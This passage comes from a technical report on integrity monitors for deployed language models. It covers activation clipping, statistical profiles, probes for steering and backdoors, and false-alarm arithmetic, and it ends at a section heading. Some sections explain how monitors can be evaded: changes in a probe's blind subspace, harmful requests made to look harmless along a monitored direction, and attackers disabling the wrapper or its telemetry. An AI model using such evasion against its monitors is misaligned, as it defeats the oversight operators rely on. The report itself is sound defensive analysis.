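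Sun, Zhu and colleagues tested seven models with 1.5 to 7.6 billion parameters, mostly in float16, on two question-answering tasks and one mathematics task. In each test, they flipped one or two bits in the output of a linear layer, and they counted an answer as corrupted only if its meaning was wrong. The table compares FT2 with Ranger and two methods designed for image transformers.

| Method | Where it limits values | Average share of corrupted answers |
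|---|---|---|
| Ranger | After activation functions | 2.83% |
| Global Clipper | Some linear layers in the attention step | 2.61% |
| MaxiMals | Outputs of the attention and feed-forward steps | 0.81% |
| FT2 | All layers selected by its rule | 0.25% |

FT2 reduced the share of corrupted answers by 92.92% on average and increased running time by 3.42%, or 8.91% in the worst case. Using limits from the long calibration instead of the first token lowered the share of corrupted answers only slightly, to 0.204%. The comparison with the three competing methods is less certain because the researchers had to write their own versions of them. Still, Ranger's poor result makes sense, because the linear layers where the faults occurred often have no activation function directly after them.

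FT2's main gap is the first pass, when it has no limits yet and can only replace NaN values. The FT2 paper argues that this pass takes less than 9% of the running time, and faults confined to it corrupted at most 0.41% of answers in the paper's test. But those answers were 60 or 180 tokens long, and the first token was often just a word like "the". Faults in that pass did much more harm in the LLMFI tests, where the first token could be the whole answer.

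FT2 also assumes that at most one fault occurs per answer, but a defective processor may make errors in bursts. An error during the first pass could raise the limits for later passes. An attacker who alters activations from the start of a request would also influence the limits meant to detect the change.

### Flagging or clipping

Ranger and FT2 repair a computation by clipping values. Clipping changes the model's activations, which an integrity wrapper may not do. If clipping changes a normal value by mistake, a verifier that replays the answer without clipping will get different activations and may blame the provider.

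A clipped value is also wrong. If a flipped bit turns 0.75 into 2.6 × 10³⁸ and the limit is 50, clipping leaves a value about 67 times the correct one. Replacing it with zero would leave a much smaller error. But if a massive activation of 4,000 slightly exceeds its limit, replacing it with zero would cause a far larger error than clipping it. Sun, Zhu and colleagues clip to the limit for this reason.

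Clipping can also hide a persistent fault. If a bit flips in a stored weight and makes one activation huge in every pass, the wrapper clips it each time, the answers look normal, and nobody reloads the weights. The same could happen with a GPU that is starting to fail. Operators who clip values should therefore log the layer, position and machine each time to spot repeated faults.

A wrapper that only flags values can use much wider limits than one that clips them. In bfloat16, flipping the highest exponent bit turns even 0.0001 into about 3 × 10³⁴. An operator could set the limit at 100 times the largest recorded value and still catch nearly all of these flips, while preventing most false alarms on unusual text. A wrapper that clips needs tighter limits because the limit also determines how large an error remains in the computation.

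## Can statistical profiles and probes recognise altered activations?

A statistical profile describes how activations normally vary together, so it can flag an unusual combination that limits on single values would miss because each value is ordinary. Profiles and probes don't need a second run of the model, and they can react to crafted inputs even though the model processes those inputs without calculation errors. They work best when the operator knows in advance what kind of change to look for.

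### Distance from the average

Suppose a wrapper records two activations on ordinary inputs. Both average 10 and have a variance of 5, so they typically differ from that average by about 2.2. They tend to rise and fall together, with a covariance of 4. One new input gives (13, 13) and another gives (13, 7). Every value is 3 away from its average, so limits set symmetrically around each average treat the two inputs alike. The second input is much more unusual, because one activation rose while the other fell.

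The Mahalanobis distance takes this into account:

$$d = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x-\mu)}$$

Here $x$ is the new set of activations, $\mu$ is the average and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix. In the example,

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 4 \\ 4 & 5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma^{-1} = \frac19 \begin{pmatrix} 5 & -4 \\ -4 & 5 \end{pmatrix}$$

For (13, 13), the expression under the root is (45 − 72 + 45)/9 = 2, so the distance is 1.41. For (13, 7), it is (45 + 72 + 45)/9 = 18, so the distance is 4.24. A threshold of 3 would flag only the second input.

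For an image classifier, the wrapper can store the average activations for each class and measure how far an input's activations are from the average for the predicted class. A chatbot has no small set of classes, so the wrapper usually has to use a single average over trusted text.

The covariance matrix grows with the square of the number of activations. For one residual-stream vector of the small Llama 3, it has 4,096 × 4,096 entries and takes 67 MB in 32-bit numbers. The wrapper would also need at least 4,097 examples to invert the matrix, and many more for a good estimate. Practical detectors therefore summarise the activations first or ignore most of the covariances.

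### Early profiles of image classifiers

In 2018 Kimin Lee and colleagues used Mahalanobis distance to detect unfamiliar images and adversarial ones. Sateesan and Dushku note in *TERMon* (2026) that many early detectors of adversarial images failed once attackers took the detectors into account.

IBM applied the idea to checking a model's integrity in a patent application filed in 2020. *Neural Flow Attestation* (Gu, Shu and colleagues, 2021) is meant for companies that run a model on someone else's cloud. Before deployment, the owner records which neurons typically activate for each output class. In the cloud, a recorder inside a protected part of the computer logs the neurons that activate for each input and sends the owner an encrypted record. The owner compares this record with the stored pattern for the class the model returned and treats a large enough deviation as a sign of tampering.

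SelfChecker looks for wrong answers instead. In *Self-Checking Deep Neural Networks in Deployment*, Xiao, Beschastnikh and colleagues (2021) tested it on three image models, where it raised an alarm on 60.56% of wrong predictions and 2.04% of correct ones. In *Self-Checking Deep Neural Networks for Anomalies and Adversaries in Deployment*, Xiao, Beschastnikh and colleagues describe how it works and add an extended version. For each class and layer, the tool places a small bell curve around every training example's activations and adds the curves together. The sum shows how common a new activation is for that class. The tool then finds the best-fitting class at each layer and raises an alarm if that class differs from the model's answer in most of a chosen set of layers. The extended version detected about 70% of adversarial images, but its false-alarm rate rose to 5.77%.

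Neither version changes the network, so both could run in a wrapper. But a model can compute its activations correctly and still give a wrong answer, so an alarm from SelfChecker isn't evidence of tampering.

*EFFECT* (Stammler, Hoefer and colleagues, 2023) compared several detectors on two small image networks. It reduced each feature map, a grid of activations, to its largest value. Mahalanobis distance correctly classified 93% of inputs as normal or abnormal on one network and 80% on the other, compared with 73% and 76% for straight-line distance. On the larger set of 1,048 feature maps, Mahalanobis distance required storing about 2 million numbers, compared with 2,096 for straight-line distance.

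An operator should expect worse results than these, for two reasons. The detector was calibrated on examples of the same kinds of abnormal input it was tested on, whereas an operator rarely knows what tampering will look like. The researchers also used images of random noise to stand in for hardware faults, so the networks still computed every activation correctly.

### TERMon

Sateesan and Dushku designed TERMon for devices such as satellites, where reloading a model after every harmless bit flip would use a lot of resources. It tracks eight numbers per input, of which two describe the input, three summarise activations, and three measure how confident the output is. The activation measures include the share of zeros in the first layer and the largest value in a later one. From 50,000 normal images, TERMon learns a range for each number within each predicted class. It flags an input if any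 number falls outside its range.

The researchers flipped between 1 and 500 random weight bits in an image classifier with about 0.6 million weights. They produced 18 damaged versions in 32-bit arithmetic, from only three sequences of flips. Eight versions lost almost no accuracy, and TERMon flagged 1.0–1.1% of their inputs, about the same as for the undamaged model. The other ten lost 50 to 74 percentage points of accuracy, and TERMon flagged 66.5–100% of their inputs, with an average of 88.1%.

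A damaged weight stays damaged, so TERMon can combine evidence from several inputs. It raises an alarm when it has flagged at least two of the last three. If it flags each input independently with probability $p$, the chance of an alarm is

$$3p^2(1-p) + p^3$$

That is 74% for the least detectable harmful version, where $p$ is 0.665, and about 0.03% for the undamaged model. Successive images from a camera often resemble each other, so real flags would not be independent and false alarms could cluster.

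Limits on individual values might have caught many of the same faults. Sateesan and Dushku observe that corrupted weights mainly produce unusually large activations, and in 8-bit arithmetic every harmful version of the model contained a NaN weight. Their experiment measured only how changed weights affect later activations, and left out faults that alter activations or arithmetic directly.

TERMon was much worse at recognising unusual inputs. The table compares its detection rates with those of Mahalanobis distance on the same eight numbers, both at a false-alarm rate of about 1%.

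| Test | TERMon | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| Heavily damaged weights | 66.5% | 66.4% |
| Unfamiliar images (house numbers) | 13.6% | 4.9% |
| Adversarial images made with the PGD method | 16.1% | 2.5% |

TERMon flagged only 1.3% of adversarial images made with a simpler method, barely more than its false-alarm rate. Unfamiliar images are hard to separate because the model is also unsure about some normal ones. One of the eight numbers, the entropy of the output, had an AUC of 0.836 for recognising house numbers, but it detected only 2.8% of them at a false-alarm rate of 1%. A check with a good AUC can therefore miss nearly everything it is meant to detect at the threshold an operator would choose.

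Reading more activations can make detection worse. When Sateesan and Dushku replaced the eight numbers with 128 averages from the last convolutional layer, Mahalanobis distance detected only 1.3% of inputs to the heavily damaged model.

A fault in one activation becomes harder to detect as a profile combines more activations into a single distance. Suppose a profile tracks $k$ independent activations, each measured in standard deviations from its average. On normal inputs, the squared distance from the average profile has a mean of $k$ and varies by about $\sqrt{2k}$. A fault that shifts one activation by 5 standard deviations adds 25. With 8 activations, the normal variation is 4, so the fault stands out. With 128, it is 16, and the fault looks much like ordinary variation. With 4,096, it is about 90, and one activation would have to shift by more than 16 standard deviations to raise the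 total by three times the normal variation. Flipping the top exponent bit easily causes a shift that large, but most other single-bit errors don't.

The decision circuit used about 7% of the logic cells on a small programmable chip. It produced a decision in two clock cycles, about 15 nanoseconds, with an estimated power consumption of 151 milliwatts. These figures exclude the work of calculating the eight numbers, which an ordinary processor did.

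### Profiles of language models

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) computes the mean and covariance of each layer's activations on trusted text and uses the distance from that mean as an anomaly score. One variant measures distance only along the directions in which normal activations vary most, which reduces computation but ignores changes in directions where normal activations hardly vary.

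Min, Pham and Sun (2026), in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, argue that those quiet directions are the most informative. Their monitor, LCF, looks at what each block adds to the residual stream at the last prompt token. It subtracts the normal average from each number, divides by that number's standard deviation, and combines the results into one score per block:

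$$s_\ell = \left\| \frac{\delta_\ell - \mu_\ell}{\sigma_\ell} \right\|_2$$

where $\delta_\ell$ is the difference between the residual stream after one block and after the next. A shift of 0.1 counts for a lot if that number normally varies by 0.01, and for little if it normally varies by 1.

This step ignores covariances between individual activations. In the next step, LCF accounts for covariances between the 28 to 48 block scores by calculating their Mahalanobis distance. Their covariance matrix is small enough to estimate from 200 normal examples with Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage, a standard correction that reduces the effect of chance patterns in a small sample. LCF sets the threshold so that about 10% of the normal examples have distances above it.

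Min and colleagues tested LCF on four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. First they planted backdoors, which make a model misbehave when the prompt contains a secret trigger. LCF missed an average of 0.7–4.2% of triggered prompts, depending on the model, when two model versions were excluded. It also detected every prompt injection that consisted of ordinary text, and 62–100% of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. It reduced throughput by less than 0.1%.

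The false-alarm rate in the backdoor tests was 12–16%, above the 10% target. The threshold is a rough estimate because only 20 of the 200 calibration examples exceed it, and new inputs may differ from those examples. LCF also flagged plainly worded harmful requests with no jailbreak, from 27% on the Llama model to 92% on the largest Qwen model. The researchers take this as a sign that larger models distinguish harmful content more clearly. For an integrity check, these are false alarms, because the models computed their activations correctly.

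The two excluded versions were already compromised during calibration, behaving as though the trigger were present even on normal prompts. LCF therefore learned the bad behaviour as normal and missed about 77% of triggered prompts. In the other backdoored models, the misbehaviour stayed dormant during calibration, so LCF could detect the difference when the trigger appeared.

These tests covered crafted inputs and weights changed in training, but not faults that arise while the model is in service. LCF also checks only the end of the prompt, so it can't detect anything that goes wrong while the model generates its answer.

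### Probes for a known direction

A probe can be more sensitive than a general profile if the operator knows which direction a change will take. The simplest probe multiplies each activation by a fixed number and adds up the results. For example, a probe with the direction (0.6, 0.8) gives 5 for the activations (3, 4). Adding (1.2, 1.6) to those activations raises the result to 7, which triggers an alarm if normal inputs give between 4 and 6.

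In *SteeringFrames*, Bissenali, Kang and Gkioxari (2026) tested such probes on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads images as well as text. They used images crafted to push its activations in a particular direction, such as one associated with flattery or refusal. The probe read the residual stream at the last prompt token, and its limits allowed 5% false alarms on matching images without the crafted change. For each crafted image, a probe on the relevant direction fired on 91–100% of 96 prompts.

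When the image contained random noise of the same size, the probes fired on at most 7% of prompts, so they were responding to the direction of the change rather than to any change. This is encouraging for detecting steering, but it also means that such a probe would miss random corruption. Probes on randomly chosen directions were much weaker, with median detection rates of 6–49% depending on the image. An attacker can also make harmful requests look harmless along the direction a monitor reads, which in one test reduced the monitor's AUC from 0.99 to 0.55.

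Random directions worked far better in Activation-DiFR, the replay method that compares small random projections. A replay provides the expected value for the same input, so normal differences come only from rounding. A probe without a replay must allow for all the variation between prompts, which can easily hide a change of the same size.

### Vectors added to the residual stream

Hostile software in the serving process could also add a vector representing a concept or behaviour, such as "London" or compliance, to the residual stream. Researchers use this technique, called activation steering, to study models.

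Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, derive how easy such a change should be to detect. If normal variation follows a bell curve with covariance $\Sigma$, the signal-to-noise ratio for a vector $v$ added with strength $\alpha$ is

$$\text{SNR} = \alpha \sqrt{v^\top \Sigma^{-1} v}$$

This ratio is the Mahalanobis length of the added vector. In the two-number example, adding (3, 3) gives a ratio of 1.41 and adding (3, −3) gives 4.24. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the best possible detector would catch the first about 41% of the time and the second 99.5%. That detector would need both the added vector and the average activation for the prompt, so these rates are upper limits for a real wrapper.

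Fonseca Rivera and Africa trained seven language models to report when a vector representing a concept had been added to their activations. They used 500 concepts for training, added the vectors about two-thirds of the way through the models' layers, and tested the models on 121 new concepts. Before training, the models reported at most 8.1% of the changes. Afterwards, they reported between 43.3% and 95.5%, with no false reports on unaltered runs in the main test. In a separate test that varied the position of the altered token, one model gave false reports 4–6% of the time.

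The trained models recognised only vectors that pointed roughly the same way as those in training. The next table gives results for equal-length vectors built by different methods. A cosine of 1 means that a vector points the same way as those built by the training method, and 0 means that it is perpendicular to them.

| How the researchers built the vector | Cosine with the training method's vectors | Share reported |
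|---|---|---|
| Same method as in training | 1.00 | 89% |
| Logistic regression | 0.86 | 91% |
| Ridge regression | 0.70 | 64% |
| First principal component | 0.29 | 1% |
| Random direction | 0.00 | 0% |

The training examples included random vectors, and in another test the model correctly did not report 94% of them as concepts. The researchers count this as a success, since they wanted the model to recognise meaning. In an integrity check it would be a serious weakness, because there is no reason to expect a hardware fault to point towards a concept.

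Training a model to report alterations changes its weights, so the method can't serve as a wrapper, but it does show that the activations contain a usable signal. The training also damaged the models. Gemma 2 9B's score on a mathematics test fell from 82.8% to 13.0%, and Qwen 2.5 32B complied with 23% of harmful requests instead of 1%, even without steering. The ability to report steering didn't help models resist it. After training, all five models tested for resistance more often gave the wrong answer that the vector was meant to produce.

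### Asking an untrained model

Some models can report changes to their activations without special training, though not reliably. In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) showed three models a list of ten labelled words. They either added a concept vector to the activations at one word or changed nothing, then asked which word had been altered, with "none" as an option. The table averages the results over six label styles.

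| Model | Altered word identified | False reports on unaltered runs |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54.5% | 10.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.3% | 37.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 65.9% | 12.2% |

Guessing among the ten words would be right 10% of the time. The models' true ability is probably lower than the table suggests, because the researchers selected the 300 concepts that the models had located best in earlier tests. The results also depended heavily on wording. With shuffled digits as labels, the Llama model gave false reports on 87% of unaltered runs. When the researchers added random vectors of the same length instead of concepts, accuracy fell below chance.

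An operator would also have to add the question to every prompt, which changes the activations for the user's request. And the answer comes from the same altered computation it is supposed to check.

An external probe avoids both problems. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, 2026) compared a probe's answers with those of OLMo 3 32B, a model whose training checkpoints are public. The researchers added a vector to the model's activations on one of nine sentences. The probe read the residual stream 24 blocks later, at the last prompt token, and the model's weights stayed fixed. The probe identified the altered sentence 99.1% of the time, compared with 89.6% for the model. Early in the model's training, the probe reached 98.3% while the model's own answers were still no better than chance.

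The model's accuracy depended heavily on where the researchers added the vector, and fell to 37.7% when they added it six blocks later. A model's failure to report a change is therefore weak evidence that nothing changed.

The probe's accuracy also overstates its usefulness to an operator. The probe only had to identify which sentence had changed, not whether one had. The added vectors were four times as long as a typical residual-stream vector, so measuring vector length alone at that point would probably have revealed them. The researchers also found that a trained probe was sensitive to changes in the wording and numbering of the sentences, which vary far more in ordinary prompts.

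### Directions that no probe reads

A probe's result doesn't change when the activations change at right angles to the probe's direction. For example, a probe with direction (0.6, 0.8) gives 5 for the activations (3, 4). Adding (−1.6, 1.2) changes the activations to (1.4, 5.2), but the result is still 5, and it would still be 5 if the added vector were a thousand times longer. If a wrapper reads ten directions of a 4,096-number vector, the activations can change along 4,086 other independent directions without affecting any of the ten results. More elaborate processing of those results can't detect such a change.

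*ServeGuard* (Dahlem and Vieira, 2026) calls these unread directions the monitor's blind subspace. For a monitor that reads the queries and keys of one attention head in GPT-2, a small older model, the blind subspace covers 640 of 768 dimensions. The values in the same layer can still carry information from this subspace into the rest of the model. A profile over all 4,096 numbers has no blind subspace, but it cannot distinguish small changes from normal variation.

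An adapter from an outside publisher might contain a backdoor that reads its trigger from the blind subspace. Dahlem and Vieira tried looking for suspicious activity there, but harmless adapters also used the subspace, and no statistic they tried could distinguish them from backdoored ones. ServeGuard instead requires publishers to build adapters that can't read the blind subspace.

An adapter is the product of two small matrices, $A$, which reads the input, and $B$, which writes the output. If the monitor's directions form the rows of a matrix $M$, the publisher has to construct $A$ as

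$$A = CM$$

for some matrix $C$. Any change $\delta$ that the monitor can't see satisfies $M\delta = 0$, so the adapter's response to it is

$$BA\delta = BCM\delta = 0$$

In the two-number example, $A$ could be (3, 4), which is 5 times the probe's direction. Applying it to the unseen change gives 3 × (−1.6) + 4 × 1.2 = 0. An adapter that used only the first number would give −1.6 and fail the test.

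The publisher proves once, cryptographically, that the equation holds, without revealing $A$ or $C$. Creating a proof took 6.4 to 48 seconds, and checking it took 96 to 347 milliseconds. Once the proof has been checked, the operator only needs to confirm that it is loading the certified adapter. On a 0.5-billion-parameter model, adapters built this way kept 98–99% of their usefulness.

The certificate covers only what the adapter adds. Activations in the blind subspace can still affect the base model, though anyone with its public weights can calculate how strongly. A bit flip or a hostile plug-in could therefore alter those activations and affect the answer without the monitor detecting it. Dahlem and Vieira exclude compromised serving systems from the guarantee. The certificate also doesn't show that the operator's chosen monitor reads the directions that matter for safety.

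### Drift and recalibration

The inputs to a service change over time. A chatbot may gain users who write in another language, or a company may start sending it long contracts. The activations then drift from the profile even though the system is working correctly. In TERMon's tests, images of house numbers triggered about 13 times as many flags as normal images. A sustained increase of that size is easy to notice, but the flag rate alone doesn't show whether the inputs or the model changed.

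An operator could distinguish a change in the inputs from a change in the system by running a fixed set of test prompts at regular intervals. If the test prompts' scores stay the same while the scores of live requests rise, the inputs have probably changed. If the test prompts' scores move too, something in the system has changed. This method won't detect a fault that affects only occasional requests.

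Separate profiles for different uses can reduce false alarms. Min and colleagues recalibrated LCF for their prompt-injection tests, using normal examples from the same email and programming tasks. However, each profile needs its own trusted examples, and rare kinds of request may not provide enough.

A model update can make a profile obsolete, because new weights produce different activations for the same text. Even light fine-tuning can change the directions a probe depends on. In the steering experiments, a change that Fonseca Rivera and Africa calculated from the original Gemma model didn't trigger a report in the fine-tuned version. Operators should expect to recalibrate after changing the weights, an adapter or the number format, and to retrain any probes whose detection rate has fallen.

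If the wrapper recalibrates by continually updating its profile from live traffic, it will start to treat a fault that lasts long enough as normal, as happened with the two compromised models in LCF's tests. The operator can avoid this by collecting the new profile on a trusted machine, with weights that match the published hash, before the updated model goes into service.

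## How often would a check raise a false alarm, and what should follow an alarm?

If a check on each multiplication raises one false alarm per million tests, about one 500-token answer in nine will trigger a false alarm. That rate is acceptable if the system responds to an alarm by repeating a few milliseconds of computation, but not if it withholds the answer, because users would then lose one good answer in nine.

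### From one check to a whole answer

Each block of the small Llama 3 contains seven multiplications by large weight matrices, four in the attention step and three in the feed-forward step. A 500-token answer takes 500 passes through 32 blocks, so a wrapper that checks them all performs 7 × 32 × 500 = 112,000 checks. With one false alarm per million checks, the chance of at least one in the answer is

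$$1-(1-10^{-6})^{112{,}000} \approx 0.106$$

or about 11%. To get only one false alarm in 10,000 answers, the operator needs a rate per check of about $10^{-4}/112{,}000 \approx 9 \times 10^{-10}$, or roughly one in a billion.

The formula assumes that false alarms are independent, but they may cluster, because a model that repeats a phrase computes similar activations each time. Clustering would put the same number of alarms into fewer answers. The average would still be 0.112 false alarms per answer, so at most 11.2% of answers can contain any.

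Khosla calibrated a checksum threshold to one false alarm per million multiplications and tested a similar assumption, that the rows within a product are independent. About 40 of each product's 4,096 rows exceeded a moderately high value. If the rows were independent, that count would have a variance of 40.55, and the measured variance was 39.93. This supports independence at moderate values but does not show that it holds at the extreme values that trigger alarms.

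Batching also changes how many answers an alarm affects. When the engine generates text for 64 requests together, each product has 64 rows, one per request. If the wrapper records only that the product failed, all 64 answers are suspect, and each answer still has an 11% chance of being affected. If it keeps a total for every row, the request involved can be identified, and that chance falls to about 0.2%.

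Khosla's threshold would raise fewer false alarms in deployment than the figure of one in a million suggests, because it allows one false alarm in about four billion rows. A 1,000-token prompt and a 500-token answer produce about 336,000 row checks, so about one such answer in 12,000 would trigger a false alarm. This assumes the threshold works as well on a real model's activations as on Khosla's random matrices.

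Rates this low are hard to confirm. If a check raises no false alarms in $n$ independent trials, the true rate is below $3/n$ with 95% confidence. The V-ABFT checksum raised no false alarms in 100,000 trials of each configuration, but one long answer needs more checks than that. The true rate could still be as high as 3 in 100,000, which would mean more than three false alarms per answer. To confirm a rate of one in a billion, an operator would need about three billion checks without a false alarm, which would take 27,000 answers of 500 tokens each on trusted hardware.

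*TrainSDC* (2026) reports that its detector for hardware errors during training raised one false alarm in 1,628 fault-free steps. With only one event, the true rate could be from about 1 in 300 to 1 in 60,000. Checking hashes of cached blocks avoids such false alarms because it needs no allowance for rounding.

### Why most alarms may be false

Suppose that one answer in a million is altered, and that a check detects 99% of altered answers and raises a false alarm on one unaltered answer in 10,000. Among 10 million answers, 10 are altered and the check finds nearly all of them. It also flags about 1,000 good answers. The share of alarms that are correct is

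$$\frac{0.99 \times 10^{-6}}{0.99 \times 10^{-6} + 10^{-4}} \approx 0.0098$$

or about 1%.

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument about software that detects break-ins on computer systems, and concluded that the false-alarm rate limits its performance. In the example here, perfect detection would raise the share of correct alarms only from 0.98% to 0.99%. Making false alarms 100 times rarer would raise it to about 50%.

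The share of alarms that are real also depends on the machine. If a defective server alters one answer in 100, 99% of the same check's alarms on that server are real. Operators should therefore count alarms for each machine. A healthy server that produces 100,000 answers a day would raise about 10 false alarms, usually between 4 and 16. A server that alters one answer in 1,000 would raise about 109 alarms, which is easy to notice even though no single alarm is convincing.

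Some false alarms come from a real fault. In the attention check by Titopoulos and colleagues, for example, a fault in the checking circuit can raise an alarm even though the model's answer is unaffected. The operator would want to know about that fault.

### Adding a second check

A second check on every flagged answer can make alarms much more reliable. If 10,000 of 10 billion answers are altered, and the second check has the same error rates as the first but makes its mistakes independently, both checks flag 9,801 of the altered answers and about 100 unaltered ones. About 99% of the confirmed alarms are then correct, and overall detection falls only from 99% to 98%. Only about one answer in 10,000 needs the second check, so the operator can use one that takes as much computation as a full replay.

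Confirming an alarm with a second check works only if the two checks go wrong for different reasons. Repeating a checksum on the same GPU doesn't qualify, because a false alarm caused by rounding would recur. Khosla ran 44 test cases repeatedly on one machine and got identical bits every time. Generating the first token twice, as Huang and colleagues propose, has a similar weakness for real errors, because both passes read the same cache. A replay on another machine is more independent, since it uses separate memory and compares activations instead of row totals.

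Comparing the text of two runs is a poor second check. Yamamoto and Matsuura found that a change in batching alone altered 11% of the answers to programming problems and 17% of the responses to medical questions that the system prompt told the model to refuse. An operator who treated every difference in wording as confirmation would accept many false alarms. A replay avoids this by comparing activations.

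### Matching the response to the fault

The best response to an alarm depends on its cause. A transient fault, such as a bit flip during a multiplication, happens once, while a persistent fault, such as a defective circuit, remains until someone repairs or replaces the part.

| Response | Transient fault | Persistent fault | Deliberate tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recompute the layer or the pass | Usually enough | May repeat the error | Fails while altered weights or software remain |
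| Evict and rebuild a cache block | Repairs the stored data | Works until the memory fails again | Works until the next alteration |
| Rerun on other hardware | Works, but costs more than necessary | Best choice | Works if the other system is clean |
| Stop the output | Rarely justified | Useful if no other machine is free | Best choice once confirmed |
| Log for later | Acceptable if errors do little harm | Reveals a failing machine over time | Keeps evidence but doesn't prevent harm |

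During decode, the wrapper can repeat the pass that raised the alarm, and the engine overwrites the keys and values that the first attempt added. At 0.112 false alarms per 500-pass answer, this adds only about 0.02% to the number of passes. The same approach works in training, where *TrainSDC* and *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) both describe systems that repeat a training step after an alarm.

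If the alarm recurs on a retry, the wrapper should compare the two results bit by bit instead of retrying again. On a fixed setup that normally gives identical results, any difference means a transient fault affected at least one of the runs. If the results are identical, either rounding caused a false alarm or the error is repeatable, and the operator needs another machine to find out which.

Meta's *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (2021) describes a CPU that consistently computed powers incorrectly for particular values. Nothing in the machine's logs or health data revealed the problem. Such a processor would give the same wrong answer again, so the operator has to rerun the request on another machine and take the faulty one out of service. If the cause is a flipped bit in a stored weight, reloading the weights from a verified file is enough.

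Replaying an answer takes more compute. In the earlier example, it took half as much compute as producing the answer, so if 11% of answers triggered a replay, total compute would rise by about 5%. With one false alarm in 10,000 answers, the increase would be negligible.

Acting quickly on a damaged cache block helps mainly by reducing the number of requests that read it. Yamamoto and Matsuura measured a 3.8% rate of harm on multiple-choice questions. At that rate, a block that served 10,000 such requests would spoil about 380 answers, but evicting it after one batch of 32 would reduce that to about one. Operators without a hash check can rebuild every block after a fixed time, which Yamamoto and Matsuura suggest as a simpler way to limit the damage, though it requires extra prefill.

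Stopping the output makes the most sense as a response to tampering, because an attacker who altered one activation may have altered others that the wrapper didn't check. But if only 1% of alarms are correct, stopping at every alarm would withhold about 100 good answers for each altered one. The operator should usually confirm the alarm before stopping the output, unless the answer would trigger something irreversible, such as a payment, where a short delay does less harm than a mistake.

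### Repairing only harmful errors

Some correct alarms don't justify a repair, because many small errors leave the answer unchanged. *ReaLM* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) presents a rule for this case. They simulated a specialised chip that runs at a lower voltage to save energy, which causes random errors in its multiplications. The chip multiplied 8-bit integers and produced 32-bit integer results.

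For each product, their rule ignores checksum differences below a size limit and counts the rest. The chip repeats the multiplication at normal voltage only if the count exceeds a second limit. With a size limit of 100 and a count limit of 3, for example, two differences of 5,000 would pass, and so would fifty of 20, but ten of 500 would trigger a repeat. The actual size limit falls as the product's total deviation grows.

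When Xie and colleagues injected errors, most layers tolerated a few large errors or many small ones, but a moderate number of medium-sized errors did serious damage. The attention output projection and the last feed-forward layer were more sensitive because a normalisation step follows them, and a single large error distorts the average and spread that this step uses to rescale the whole vector. These layers need repair after even a few large errors.

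ReaLM's limits allow a small loss of quality, either a rise of 0.3 in perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) or a 0.5% drop in accuracy. In the layer that computes keys in OPT-1.3B, lowering the voltage from 0.9 to 0.72 volts raised perplexity by 18.54 without protection and by 0.29 with ReaLM. ReaLM used 23% less energy than earlier methods. Energy savings varied by type of layer, from 2–3% in the sensitive ones up to 35.83%. The extra circuits took up 1.42% of the chip's area and 1.79% of its power.

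An ordinary GPU wrapper can't use these limits unchanged. Integer sums are exact, so any difference in ReaLM's checksums is a real error, and the rule only determines which errors to repair. In bfloat16, the wrapper first needs a tolerance for rounding. Xie and colleagues also left out permanent faults and memory errors. Their method doesn't cover decoding for a single user either, because such chips usually handle it in a separate unit.

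The rule is better suited to random faults than to attacks because its limits are based on the average damage random errors did on benchmarks. An attacker's changes aren't random, so they can do more harm than that average without exceeding the limits. If tampering is possible, even one unexplained error in exact arithmetic deserves investigation. The chip should therefore log the errors it ignores.

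### Checking before or after the text is sent

A blocking check holds back the text until the check finishes, while an asynchronous check runs in the background as the user reads. Cloud providers offer the same choice for content filters. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes a synchronous mode, which scans each piece of an answer before sending it, and an asynchronous mode, which sends text immediately and blocks only what comes after a detected problem.

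The delay from blocking can be small. Llama 3.1 8B took about 7 milliseconds per token in the serving tests described earlier, so holding back 20 tokens delays the text by 0.14 seconds. A checksum that the GPU computes during the pass should easily finish in that time. A replay on another machine may not, especially if it has to wait for a free GPU. If the result arrives two seconds late, the user has already received about 285 more tokens.

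An operator can wait for the checksums before releasing output but run the replays asynchronously. For a chatbot, a late alarm can still lead to a correction or a warning. A late alarm is less useful when the model acts as an agent, because a correction can't undo an email the agent has already sent. The operator could let an agent generate text freely but wait for the replay before carrying out an action.

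### When the monitor itself fails

A wrapper may crash, run out of time or lose data, and the operator has to decide in advance whether the model should continue without it. If Microsoft's content filter is down or too slow, the user gets an unfiltered answer, along with an error message that the receiving software can read. The LMSM monitor described earlier instead treats a missing reading as a failed check.

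If the only concern is random faults, it is usually reasonable to keep answering requests when the monitor is unavailable. If the monitor is unavailable for one request in 1,000, stopping would reject 1,000 requests out of every million. If random faults alter one answer in a million, the chance that they alter any of those 1,000 is about 0.1%.

That calculation assumes that monitor failures are unrelated to the faults the monitor is meant to detect. A failing GPU might cause both, and an attacker might disable the monitor. Where tampering is a serious concern, a missing result should count as an alarm. A less disruptive option is to deliver the answer marked as unchecked, keep the prompt and the tokens, and replay them once the monitor works again.

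The same choice arises when the monitor can't keep up with the traffic. DMI-Lib can either slow the model down or skip some requests. If it skips 30% of requests at random, a check that detects 99% of the altered answers it examines will detect only about 69% of all altered answers. Yu and colleagues let the operator specify which requests the tool should keep observing, so it can still cover the highest-stakes requests.

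## What protects the wrapper itself?

A wrapper is ordinary software that often shares a process and GPU memory with the model. Software that can change an activation there can usually also change the wrapper's stored row sums, tolerance or verdict. Zhang and colleagues list tampering with telemetry, the data a monitoring system collects, among the threats to deployed language models.

Random faults threaten the wrapper much less than attackers do, because an attacker can choose the few bytes that stop the check from raising alarms. For the small Llama 3, the row sums of all seven large matrices in each of the 32 blocks total about 1.2 million numbers, or 5 MB in 32-bit format. The weights take up 16 GB, so a random bit flip is about 3,000 times more likely to hit a weight than a row sum. A damaged row sum also tends to disagree with correct outputs, causing false alarms that the operator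 will notice.

### Moving the checker elsewhere

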